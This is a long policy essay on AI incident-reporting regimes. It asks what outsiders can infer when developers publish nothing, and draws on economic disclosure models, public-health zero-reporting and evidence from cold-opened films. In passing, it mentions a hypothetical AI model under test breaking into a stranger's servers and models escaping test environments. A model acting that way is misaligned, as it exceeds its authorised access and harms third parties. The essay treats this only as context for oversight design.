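# Designing AI disclosure regimes where silence carries information

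## What a missing report can mean

AI incident reporting means telling an authority or the public about harmful or dangerous events that involve an AI system, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or the theft of the files that make up a model. Several governments now require it of the companies that build the most capable models. A disclosure regime is the set of rules for what those companies must report, when, and to whom. The rules also determine what outsiders can conclude when no report appears, which is most of the time, though people tend to judge the rules by the reports they bring in.

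Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are legally required to report serious incidents to a state agency, which keeps the reports confidential. Over one year, Alder has no incident. Birch has one, in which a model under test gets into a stranger's servers, and reports it within the week. Cedar has a similar incident, but its managers decide to tell nobody. In January a journalist searches for published incident reports and finds none from any of the three, so the public record doesn't show which developer had no incident, which reported one and which concealed one.

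### Who knows what

Alder, Birch and Cedar are hypothetical frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Real examples include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Frontier developers run the models and keep the logs, so if anyone sees an incident early, it is usually their staff.

The agency in the example is a regulator, meaning any public authority that receives reports or enforces the duty to file them. A regulator may know much more than it is allowed to publish. The journalist is an outsider, meaning someone who sees only the published record. Researchers, customers, insurers and most legislators are also outsiders.

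An outside evaluator, an organization that a developer lets in to examine its models or safeguards, sees some of what the staff see. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR got access to the most capable internal models of four developers. The terms let each company redact non-public information about itself, and let any company leave silently before it had approved such information for the report. A reader could not have told whether another company had started the exercise and dropped out.

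The developers' head start matters more in AI than in many industries. Unlike a plane crash, a model's misbehavior inside its developer's own computers may have no witnesses outside the firm. The public may never have heard of the model, since frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release, as Delaney points out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The companies use these models for sensitive jobs, such as generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers and the public see too little of this use to measure its risks. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which studies AI misbehavior through criminology, adds that the organization operating an AI agent also controls the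 record of what the agent did, the labels put on it and the timing of any disclosure.

Волunteers and international bodies run public databases of AI incidents, but these contain only what someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, and two of the best known take their cases from news articles (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). They therefore miss incidents known only to the developer. Even when an incident is known, a missing disclosure can be ambiguous. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Where a filing omitted the relevant risk, the comparison could not show whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

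### Five readings of silence

When a developer has published nothing, there are five things that may have occurred.

| Reading | What took place | Was a report due? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | There was no incident | No | Non-publication |
| Nobody noticed | An incident occurred and the developer did not detect it | No, where the duty starts at discovery | Non-publication |
| Below the threshold | Staff knew of the event, but it did not meet the legal definition | No | Non-publication |
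| Reported, not published | The developer filed a report and the authority kept it confidential | Yes, and the developer filed it | Non-publication |
| Reportable, not reported | The developer knew of a reportable event and filed nothing | Yes, and the developer did not file it | Non-compliance |

Non-compliance means that a developer did not file a report that was legally due. Non-publication means that the public sees no report, either because the developer filed it only with an authority or because none was due. In the example, only Cedar is non-compliant, so a journalist who wrote that all three developers had "failed to report" would be wrong about the other two.

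Even in fields with far better data, it is hard to tell a year without incidents from a year when nobody was looking. In a study of malaria surveillance, *Freedom from infection*, two health facilities each reported long runs of zero cases, so a reader with only the case counts could not have told them apart. One facility tested large numbers of people every month, which made its zeros believable. The other tested one or two people a month while seeing an average of 337 patients with fever, and a statistical model put the true level of infection there at anywhere from 0 to 150 per 10,000 people.

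AI developers' monitoring is partial too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure counts only detected incidents, so it doesn't estimate how many both people and monitors missed. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors had covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two of the cases it disclosed in 2026. The class "nobody noticed" can also include developers who would rather not look. If the law separately requires monitoring, such a developer breaks that duty, but it still owes no incident report about an event it never found.

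Thresholds cause a different problem, because people disagree about what counts as an incident. Some definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compare include near misses, while others require actual harm, so the same event can be an incident in one database and not in another. A law can set a single definition, but the developer is usually the first to apply it, and does so alone. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this process becomes circular when the definition depends on contested ideas such as deception by a model. Nobody can tell whether an event qualifies without investigating it, but the report was supposed to supply the facts for that investigation. If a developer reads the definition narrowly and files no report, outsiders can't tell whether it did so in good faith.

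### When silence is evidence

Most people reason from silence every day, often soundly. If nobody has told you that the city's main bridge fell down this morning, it is probably standing. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) starts from Sanford Goldberg's account of when this kind of inference is reliable. His five conditions are, roughly, that a source exists, covers the subject reliably, has had enough time to report, and has stayed silent, and that you would have received any report it made. All five hold for the bridge. The last fails for Birch, because the report went to an agency that does not pass it on. A developer that barely monitors its models does not meet the second condition, reliable coverage.

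As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 developers and 300 of them have one incident each in a year. Staff notice four incidents in five. A quarter of the incidents they notice meet the legal definition, and developers report nine in ten of those. The agency publishes nothing, so all 1,000 developers are publicly silent: 700 because nothing happened, 60 because nobody noticed the incident, 180 because it fell below the threshold, 54 because the report is in the agency's files, and 6 because the developer broke the law by not reporting. An outsider who knew the base rate should put the chance that a given developer had an incident at 30% both before and after looking for public reports, since developers are silent whether or not they had one. A reader who took silence as a sign of lawbreaking would be wrong about 994 of the 1,000 developers.

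If the agency publishes the reports, 54 come out, and 246 of the 946 developers that remain silent had an incident, or 26%. That is a small gain for a large change in policy. If the legislature also lowers the threshold so that every incident the staff notice is reportable, and developers still report nine in ten, 216 reports come out and only 84 of the 784 silent developers had an incident, or about 11%.

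In general, let π be the chance of an incident before anyone looks, and q the chance that an incident ends in a public report. Then the chance that a silent developer had one is

P(incident | silence) = π(1 − q) / (1 − πq).

Here q is the product of four rates: how often staff notice the event, how often it qualifies, how often the developer files, and how often the authority publishes. If any of these is zero, silence has no evidential value. Lowering the threshold also raises the number of developers in breach from 6 to 24, but only because more reports are due.

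The calculation's main weakness is that it treats the four rates as fixed. Developers choose whether to file and how hard to look, and both choices may depend on what they expect outsiders to infer from their silence.

### Three choices that fix what silence means

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the designer of any reporting system has to specify which events count, what a report must contain, who reports, and who receives the information. I would not weight these equally when interpreting a missing report.

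 Three choices do most of the work: what triggers a report, who receives it, and whether outsiders know who owes one.

An event-triggered report is due only when a defined event occurs. Bommasani and colleagues observe that this burdens developers only when something has gone wrong. But nobody expects a report the rest of the time, so a missing one goes unnoticed. A periodic report is due on fixed dates whatever has happened, so anyone waiting for it can see that it is missing. The two are easy to combine. *Establishing an early warning surveillance system in jails in Calabarzon, the Philippines* describes a pilot in which jail nurses reported any cluster of disease within 24 hours of detecting it, and in weeks without one filed a form stating that there had been none. The designers added the weekly form to check that no event had gone unreported.

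**The recipient.** A report can go to an authority, to the public, or to both in different versions. Confidential filing protects trade secrets and security details, and it may make developers more candid, but it leaves outsiders no better informed. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports sit inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and loses most of the benefit. One compromise is marked withholding, in which the authority publicly notes that it is withholding something and gives the reason. Under that rule, the journalist would learn that Birch had filed something, but not what.

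Outsiders cannot count missing reports without knowing how many to expect. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audits that New York City requires of certain hiring software. They found audits from 18. Because each employer largely decides for itself whether its software falls under the rule, the researchers could not call the other 373 non-compliant. An employer might use no such software, might have judged its software exempt, or might have done the audit and chosen not to post it, and the researchers list four further possibilities. They use the term "null compliance" to mean that the public cannot tell whether an employer has complied. The remedy is a public register of everyone who owes reports.

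Each choice changes what the journalist can learn about the three developers. If reports become public but remain event-triggered, the journalist learns about Birch's incident but still can't tell Alder from Cedar. If reports become periodic but stay confidential, the agency can ask Cedar for its missing report, but the journalist learns nothing. With periodic public reports and a register, Alder states that it had no incidents, Birch describes its own, and Cedar must either leave its entry blank or lie in a public report. Even this design does not expose incidents that nobody noticed, so a developer that barely monitors its models can honestly file the same statement as Alder.

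### Three borrowed ideas

Alder's statement is a nil report, a required declaration that there was nothing to report in a period. Public health officials call the practice zero-reporting. *Surveillance Training for Ebola Preparedness in Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Senegal, and Mali* describes how designated reporters in Guinea-Bissau, Senegal and Mali sent a daily text message with the number of new suspected cases during Ebola preparations. *From test result to surveillance record* (Elmi, 2026), a review of malaria data in Africa, shows why an explicit zero is needed. A blank entry in those data may mean that no case occurred, that the clinic offered no service, that nobody counted, or that the facility failed to report. If Cedar knows of its incident and files a nil report anyway, it has filed a false nil report. This is a more definite wrong than saying nothing, and it gives an investigator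 a statement to test.

A warrant canary uses a missing nil report as a signal. A company that expects a secret government order, one it would be forbidden to reveal, regularly publishes a statement that it has received none. When the statement disappears, readers infer that an order has arrived.

In economics, unraveling is the result that, under certain conditions, every party except the worst discloses voluntarily, because audiences take silence as bad news. In the example, Alder would publish evidence of its clean year to avoid suspicion, and Cedar's silence would then reveal that its own year was not clean. But Alder needs some way to prove that nothing happened, because Cedar could just as easily claim a clean year.

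## Why silence can signal bad news, and when it does not

Since 1981, economists have worked out when unraveling happens, where it stops, and how the law helps or hinders it. Their models describe sellers of goods and shares, but the parts have counterparts in incident reporting. The seller is a developer, quality is its safety record, and the price is whatever the developer gains from outsiders' good opinion, such as customers or cheaper insurance.

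### How silence unravels

In a simple example, a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the number and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 can get more than that by proving their quality, so they do. The remaining silent sellers have qualities 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the seller with quality 3 now gains by proving it. The remaining two average 1.5, so the seller with quality 2 proves it as well. Only the seller with quality 1 stays silent, so buyers pay 1 when a seller says nothing.

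Buyers can reason through all these rounds at once. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box can conclude that it is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" on the label. By the same logic, a buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Grossman assumes the seller is a monopolist with no repeat customers, because such a seller seems to have the strongest incentive to hide poor quality, and finds that even this seller gains nothing by hiding it.

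Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but not falsify them. In his proof, any seller can get a price equal to its true quality by proving that quality, so no seller will accept less. If buyers judge correctly on average, the average price equals the average quality, which is 3 in the example above. One seller could then get more than its quality only if another got less, which no seller would accept. So each seller gets exactly what its product is worth, and nobody gains by staying silent.

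Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. He told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" because it fails when disclosure is costly. It also fails unless the audience knows the seller has the information, somebody can check the proof, and the audience assumes the worst of anyone who holds back. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists three obstacles studied by earlier researchers: the audience may not know whether the sender has any evidence, disclosure may cost something, and some of the audience may be naive. All three are likely to arise in AI incident reporting.

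### "We did not know"

A developer that reports no incidents may have seen none because it barely looked. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) built the standard model of silence that may come from having no evidence. In Dye's version, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes it, a sender with evidence can disclose it truthfully or pretend to have none. A sender without evidence says nothing and, as Dye (2015) explains in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, cannot credibly show that it has nothing to disclose.

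Let quality now take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and let p be the chance that a seller knows its own quality. Call the price that buyers pay for a silent seller's product t. An informed seller hides any quality below t, since silence pays better, and discloses any quality above it. The silent sellers are therefore a mixture. Those who know nothing make up a share 1 − p of all sellers and have an average quality of ½. Those who are hiding something make up a share pt and have an average quality of t/2. The price of silence must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

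t = [(1 − p) · ½ + pt · t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a seller knows its quality (p) | Quality below which it hides (t) | Silent sellers, as a share of all sellers | Sellers hiding something, as a share of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
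| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half of sellers are informed (p = 0.5), most silent sellers have nothing to disclose, and a reader who accuses one of hiding something is wrong about 71% of the time. At p = 0.99, the accusation is wrong about 10% of the time. When p reaches 1, the disclosure threshold t falls to 0 and every seller discloses, as in Grossman's model.

A reporting rule can raise p by requiring developers to monitor their models and by letting outsiders see that they do. Outsiders are then less likely to believe "We did not know", so more developers find that silence hurts them more than a report would. But t depends on the square root of 1 − p, so it stays well above zero until p is very close to 1. To bring t down to 0.01, outsiders would have to be about 99.99% sure that the developer knows its own record. The sellers still hiding are always the worst ones. That may be tolerable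 in a market for apples, but incident reporting exists mainly for the worst cases, so reputation alone is a poor substitute for a legal duty.

The excuse also hurts honest sellers. At p = 0.9, sellers who really know nothing have an average quality of 0.5, but buyers pay them only 0.24 because they look the same as sellers hiding bad results. An honest seller would gladly pay an auditor to certify that it knows nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that no private auditor could do this, though the state might, since it can compel testimony and issue subpoenas. For AI, that is a reason to give the regulator access to developers' logs, so it can vouch for a developer that looked properly and found nothing.

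### When disclosure costs something

A developer may keep quiet because reporting is costly, even when everyone knows it is well informed. Verrecchia (1983) modelled such costs, which include those that arise when competitors and others use what a firm reveals. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) quotes one of his examples, in which the United Auto Workers union pressed for fewer labor concessions after Chrysler's chairman announced that the company's fortunes had improved. An AI developer might fear that an incident report will show rivals how it trains its models or show attackers a weakness to exploit.

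Suppose quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, every seller knows its own, and disclosure costs k. If everyone below t is silent, buyers pay the average of that group, t/2. A seller at t must be indifferent between paying to disclose and staying silent, so t − k = t/2, which gives t = 2k. If disclosure costs 5% of the range of quality, the bottom 10% of sellers stay silent, and if it costs 20%, the bottom 40% do. At k = ½ nobody discloses. Buyers know that every silent seller has chosen not to disclose its quality, but when disclosure costs 20% they can't distinguish a product worth 0.39 from one worth 0.01.

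Ignorance and cost together produce more silence than either does alone. With p = 0.9 and k = 0.05, sellers hide anything below 0.29, compared with 0.24 from ignorance alone and 0.10 from cost alone. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine the two in a model where each sender privately knows its own disclosure cost. They find that senders disclose more when these frictions are smaller or when the audience is more uncertain about the underlying value. They also find that a positive cost doesn't always prevent full unraveling, especially when outcomes have heavy tails, where extreme values are fairly common. If a silent developer might be hiding a catastrophe, a developer with a middling record has more reason to pay to disclose it, so the uniform example may overstate how much costs matter.

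The obvious step for a reporting rule is to make k small. A short standard form, with the sensitive details in a confidential annex, would keep k lower than a long public narrative would. A badly drafted law can raise k. Grossman warned that a broad duty to disclose everything material exposes sellers to lawsuits after any bad outcome. They respond by disclosing so much, some of it irrelevant, that the disclosures no longer reveal quality.

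He did see a case for a duty to report only defects. A house has so many parts that could be faulty that vouching for each one would cost far more than naming the faults the seller knows about. The same reasoning supports event-triggered reporting in AI, where a developer reports only what went wrong. But outsiders then have to read silence as "no known defects" without anyone having checked.

### Claims nobody can check, and readers who do not suspect

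If buyers can't check what sellers say, every seller claims quality 5 and the claim is worthless. Good and bad sellers then get the same price, which economists call the lemons problem. Alder's claim of a clean year is close to this case because it is hard to check. A developer can prove that an incident happened by publishing the relevant logs, but to prove that none happened, it would have to open all its logs and show that they were complete. Marinovic and Varas describe the same asymmetry in a space shuttle, where one broken component proves that the shuttle is unfit to fly, but proving that it is fit requires examining every component.

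Milgrom acknowledges that his result assumes buyers can verify both facts about the product and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer that files a nil report makes almost the same statement about its incidents, so the unraveling logic applies only if someone outside the developer has the power to check that statement against the records.

Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyers assume that everything else is no better than the worst fact they have seen. A developer that chooses which evaluations to publish is in a similar position. A rule can prevent this selection by fixing in advance what every report must cover, so that readers can spot an omission as easily as a bad result.

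Warranties partly solve the problem of proof. Grossman shows that where buyers can't check quality but will notice a breakdown, a seller can promise to pay if the product breaks, and buyers will distrust any seller that offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly post a bond that it forfeits if an unreported incident from that year later comes to light. But unlike a product breakdown, an incident inside a developer's own computers may never surface, so a bond would need inspections or protected informants to help uncover incidents.

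The remaining condition is that readers are sceptical of silence. Suppose that a share n of readers takes every silent seller to be average, that the rest reason correctly, and that the seller receives a blend of the two prices. With informed sellers and free disclosure, the price of silence is t = n · ½ + (1 − n) · t/2, so t = n/(1 + n). If one reader in five is naive, the bottom 17% of sellers stay silent. If half are, the bottom third do. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* similarly concludes that a small fraction of consumers who always buy as if the product were very safe raises sellers' profits and weakens their incentive to disclose. Experiments can measure how common naive readers are. In the meantime, a rule can help them by requiring the regulator to publish "no report received" next to a developer's name, since they are more likely to react to a visible entry than to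 an absence.

### The incentive not to look

The calculations so far treat p, the chance that a seller knows its own quality, as fixed, but sellers choose how hard to look. A developer that must report every incident it knows about can monitor less, learn of fewer incidents, and still comply with the rule.

In the example with p = 0.5 and t = 0.41, a seller that may hide bad results can test its product without risk. If the result is below 0.41, the seller says nothing and gets 0.41, the same as without a test. If the result is higher, it publishes and gains the difference. The test is worth (1 − 0.41)²/2 on average, or about 0.17. If testing costs less than that for half of all sellers, that half will test.

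If the law requires sellers to disclose every result, silence means that a seller has not tested, so buyers pay it the overall average, 0.5. Testing also brings in 0.5 on average, because good and bad results cancel out. Testing therefore no longer benefits the seller, and any seller that has to pay for a test will skip it.

The contrast is sharpest when testing is free, a case that Polinsky and Shavell credit Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) with examining. A seller that may hide results loses nothing by testing, so every seller tests. Buyers know this, so no seller can credibly claim not to have tested. Buyers therefore take silence as bad news, which leads to full disclosure. Under a duty to disclose, the same seller has no reason to test. A legal duty to publish results could therefore leave the public with less information than no duty.

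In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing keeps some value for a firm under a duty to disclose, because knowing how risky its product is helps it set a better price. But that value is likely to be too low. If demand is linear, it is half of what the information is worth to society. Letting firms stay silent makes testing more valuable to them, because a firm that tests can hide bad results, and a firm that doesn't test gets a lower price from buyers who suspect it is hiding them. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either regime can be better overall. A duty to disclose gives buyers the bad news and lets them correctly infer that a silent firm hasn't tested, while letting firms hide results leads to more testing and therefore more published good news.

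This is a serious objection to reporting duties, but it has less force for incidents than for ordinary products. In the model, voluntary disclosure brings out only more good news, because firms don't disclose the bad results of their extra tests, while an incident regime exists to bring out bad news. The buyers in the model also bear the harm themselves, whereas an AI incident can hurt people who never dealt with the developer, such as the owner of the servers that Birch's AI model got into. But the model leaves out the benefit of a developer finding a fault and fixing it without telling anyone. If most of the value of monitoring lies in such repairs, there is more reason to worry that reporting duties will discourage monitoring.

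Economists disagree about how well firms' incentives to test match society's interests. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* replies that mandatory disclosure does not achieve the ideal result when owners know more than buyers even before investigating. AI developers usually do, because they trained the models.

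Liability also changes a firm's incentive to investigate risks. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes however careful it was, Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome. Customers expect compensation, so they don't need to study the risk, and the firm still wants to know its likely costs. Under a negligence rule, where only careless firms pay, the original problem returns. A legislature worried about willful ignorance could therefore make developers liable for harm from incidents, including those they didn't notice.

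The more direct remedy is to require firms to investigate their products as well as report what they find. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate testing, it should require firms to disclose the results. But regulators know less than firms about what is worth testing. They cite US rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test their products against a flame for 30 minutes but did not have to measure how toxic the smoke was. A monitoring rule for AI would need to specify which models it covers, including those a developer uses only internally, what share of their activity the developer must check, and how long it must keep the logs.

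If the rule lets developers choose their tests, a developer can pick one that is unlikely to find anything. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure (2022)* describes earlier models in which the sender chooses a test from a menu, sees the result, and then either discloses it or pretends that the test found nothing. Registering tests with the regulator before running them would remove the option to pretend.

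In a model by Dahm, González and Porteiro, an agency spends resources to find out whether a firm withheld information, and fines the firm if it did. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also leads firms to search for less information. Inspectors should therefore check how well a developer monitors its models, as well as whether it reported what it found.

### What penalties do to silence

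Heavier penalties for hiding information can, surprisingly, reduce disclosure. In Dye's (2017) model, from *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, a seller discloses less often when the damages for hiding information rise, and also when the chance of detection rises.

The penalty can lead more sellers to hide bad news because the buyer receives the money. After the sale, an investigator looks into every silent seller and detects hiding with probability q. A seller that is caught must pay the buyer β times the amount the buyer overpaid. Buyers will therefore pay more for a silent seller's product, since it comes with a possible claim for damages, and the higher price tempts more sellers to hide. Because the penalty is proportional to the overpayment, a seller that gains 0.1 by hiding expects to pay qβ × 0.1, so it still profits if qβ is less than 1.

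Putting this rule into the uniform example changes the equation for the threshold to

p(1 − qβ)t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0.

With p = 0.9 and no penalty, sellers hide anything below 0.24, as before. With qβ = 0.5 they hide anything below 0.30, and with qβ = 0.9 anything below 0.42. Once qβ exceeds 1, the incentive reverses, and sellers do best by disclosing bad results and withholding good ones. If investigators catch one case of hiding in four, qβ exceeds 1 only when damages are more than four times the overpayment.

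Dye's result depends on the damages going to the same people who set the price. If the state instead collects a fixed fine, buyers have no reason to pay extra when the seller is silent. In the same example, an expected fine of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.24 to 0.15, and an expected fine of 0.5 stops the hiding altogether, so silence means only that the seller doesn't know. If an AI reporting law is meant to have this ordinary deterrent effect, fines should go to the state and be high enough to outweigh what the developer with the worst record gains by hiding.

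Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023) model deterrence and insurance as opposing effects of shareholder lawsuits to explain mixed empirical results. In their model, when litigation risk falls, firms disclose less very bad news because they have less to fear from lawsuits, but more mildly bad news because investors in silent firms can expect less compensation. This is a reason for a regime aimed at the gravest incidents to keep penalties strong, even if it then receives fewer reports of minor ones.

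### When silence becomes good news

Marinovic and Varas model a firm whose value switches between high and low over time, and only the manager sees when it changes. The manager has to pay to prove good news but can announce bad news for free. If the manager hides a low value and the public learns of it from another source, the manager faces a penalty. One of their real examples is the drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees had told the government about two internal studies that the company had concealed.

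Without a penalty for hiding bad news, investors gradually lose confidence in a silent firm. Eventually a manager with good news will pay to prove it, so investors infer bad news if the manager stays silent at that point. If the penalty is strong enough, investors expect managers to announce bad news, so they take silence as a favorable sign, and managers with good news can stop paying to prove it. The firm may be better off under the threat of litigation because it saves the cost of disclosing.

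Silence can't become completely reassuring this way unless the threat is very large. If investors were certain that every manager with bad news would announce it, they would pay full value for a silent firm, and a manager with bad news would keep quiet to collect that value. So managers with bad news sometimes announce it and sometimes hide it, at a rate that leaves them indifferent between the two. Suppose a loss of value is permanent, outsiders discover bad news at rate μ, and the expected penalty when they do is θ, with full value set to 1. Investors' confidence in a silent firm then drifts down to μθ and stays there. If μθ is 0.8, they remain 80% confident that all is well. Managers always announce bad news only when μθ reaches 1.

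This is the best theoretical case for an event-triggered duty without nil reports. If discovery is likely enough and the penalty is large enough, outsiders can take a developer's silence as mild good news, and developers with nothing to report avoid the paperwork. A legislature can write the penalty, θ, into law, but it has less control over the chance of discovery, μ, and a heavy fine that nobody expects to pay adds little to what outsiders can infer from silence.

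Managers hide bad news for longer when they hope the firm's value will recover, because the problem may go away before anyone finds it. Marinovic and Varas point to a survey in which some chief financial officers said they did this. A developer that has found a serious fault and expects to patch it within days has the same motive. The law can remove that motive by requiring a report whether or not the developer has since fixed the fault.

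Rewards for informants are one way to raise μ. Under the US False Claims Act, a whistle-blower whose lawsuit the Justice Department joins can receive 15% to 25% of the money recovered. Marinovic and Varas add a whistle-blower to their model who investigates only when the expected reward covers the cost. Some hiding then always remains, however large the penalty. If there were none, the whistle-blower would have nothing to find and would stop looking, which would make hiding safe again. Confidence in a silent firm can settle no higher than 1 minus the ratio of the whistle-blower's cost to the reward. This ceiling is 90% if the reward is ten times the expected cost of uncovering a hidden case, and 50% if it is twice the cost. A regulator that commits to random inspections could raise confidence above the ceiling, because its inspectors would keep looking even after finding nothing for a long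 time.

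## Whether people and markets read silence as bad news

In the models above, silence hurts a seller only to the extent that its audience is suspicious. Economists have studied how suspicious real audiences are in laboratory games and in the markets for films, food, restaurant meals and shares.

### A disclosure game

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) turns the theory into a simple two-player game. The sender has private information and chooses whether to reveal it. The receiver sees either the information or the sender's silence, and then acts. The game leaves out most of the complications of a real market. For example, the sender always has the information, so can't plead ignorance. Unraveling should therefore be more likely in this game than in a real market.

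Senders disclosed only part of their information, revealing what was favorable and withholding what was unfavorable. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were correct. Receivers mostly acted in line with the beliefs they stated, but many of them believed silence to be less bad than it was. Their mistake was therefore in what they inferred from silence, and it gave senders a good reason to stay silent.

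Buyers' error doesn't have to be large to stop unraveling. Take the earlier example, in which quality runs from 1 to 5, and suppose that only sellers with quality 1 or 2 are silent. Their true average is 1.5. If buyers guess 1.8, a seller with quality 2 still does better by proving it, and unraveling continues until only sellers with quality 1 are silent. If buyers guess 2.2, a seller with quality 2 does better by saying nothing, so sellers with quality 1 and 2 both stay silent.

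Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Receivers who learn after each round what a silent sender was hiding can correct this mistake, but outsiders who watch AI developers rarely get such feedback. A journalist who wrongly decides that Cedar's silence is harmless will probably never find out, so the game without feedback is closer to their situation.

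The receivers in the game were not regulators, insurers or investors, who have more at stake and may be more suspicious. The game also can't measure what happens when receivers are unsure whether the sender knows anything, as is usual with AI incidents. It shows only that naive receivers are one cause of hidden bad news.

### Films that critics could not see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release. Sometimes they don't, a practice called a cold opening, and moviegoers have to decide whether to see the film on its first weekend without reviews. The studio has seen the film and could screen it for critics at little cost, so a suspicious moviegoer should take the missing reviews as a bad sign.

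Films that studios withhold from critics before release, known as cold openings, do tend to be worse. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, collected all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 US theaters between 2000 and 2009. They ranked the films by critics' scores, using post-release reviews for the cold-opened films. The cold-opened films ranked 32 percentile points below the others on average, at about the 22nd percentile. No studio withheld a film that critics went on to rate highly.

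Moviegoers seem not to have recognized that a film was likely to be worse when its studio "cold-opened" it, withholding it from critics before release. Among the 1,303 films with complete data, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, found that cold-opened films earned 10% to 30% more in the United States than would be predicted from their quality, budget, advertising, stars, genre and other features. Viewers were also disappointed, rating cold-opened films on IMDb about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had reviewed in advance. That is what one would expect if some of them had bought a ticket only because they overestimated the film.

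To explain the pattern, Brown and colleagues borrowed a model from laboratory research, the cognitive hierarchy, which sorts people by how many steps of reasoning they take. Someone who takes no steps thinks that studios withhold films at random, and expects a cold-opened film to be average, or 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Someone who takes one step thinks that studios exploit such people by withholding everything below 50, and so expects 25. In general, someone who takes k steps expects

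E(k) = ½ × (the average expectation of people who take fewer than k steps).

The number of steps people take follows a Poisson distribution, so the average determines the share of people at each step. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* estimated that moviegoers take between one and two steps on average, similar to estimates from experiments. With an average of 1.5, the model gives these expectations.

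| Steps of reasoning | Share of moviegoers | Quality they expect (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 25 |
| 2 | 25% | 17.5 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 |
| 4 or more | 7% | 14 |

The audience's average expectation is about 27, whereas under full unraveling it would be 0. People who take no steps of reasoning are a fifth of the audience but contribute two fifths of that average. Even the most careful reasoners in the table expect well above zero, because they know that studios are making decisions with the whole audience in mind, including people who reason less carefully.

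Moviegoers' naivety probably doesn't explain all of the higher revenue estimates. In the regressions, a critics' rating ten percentile points higher goes with about 5% more revenue, so a film that moved from the 22nd percentile to the 50th would gain around 15%. Counting fans' ratings as well roughly doubles the gain. A premium of 30% would therefore require almost every moviegoer to treat withheld films as average, which is far more naivety than the table implies. Brown and colleagues warn that studios may withhold the films that benefit most from it. They checked one such possibility, that a withheld film is bad but has an unusually good trailer. Studios should advertise such films heavily, but among withheld films heavy advertising went with a smaller premium.

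Two other patterns are harder to explain unless some moviegoers were naive. First, the premium was weaker abroad, especially in Mexico, where films typically opened later and American reviews were already available. Silence seems to have raised revenue more where it kept moviegoers uninformed. Second, studios cold-opened a larger share of films over time, about 6% from 2000 to 2005 and about 18% from 2006 to 2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios at first overestimated how suspicious moviegoers were, noticed that unreviewed films did well anyway, and learned faster than their customers. In the earlier period the premium was too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for naivety comes mainly from the later years.

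If studios did learn this way, a reporting regime could appear to work in its first years and then weaken. Developers will report if they expect outsiders to punish silence. Once a few have kept quiet without being punished, the others may stop reporting too.

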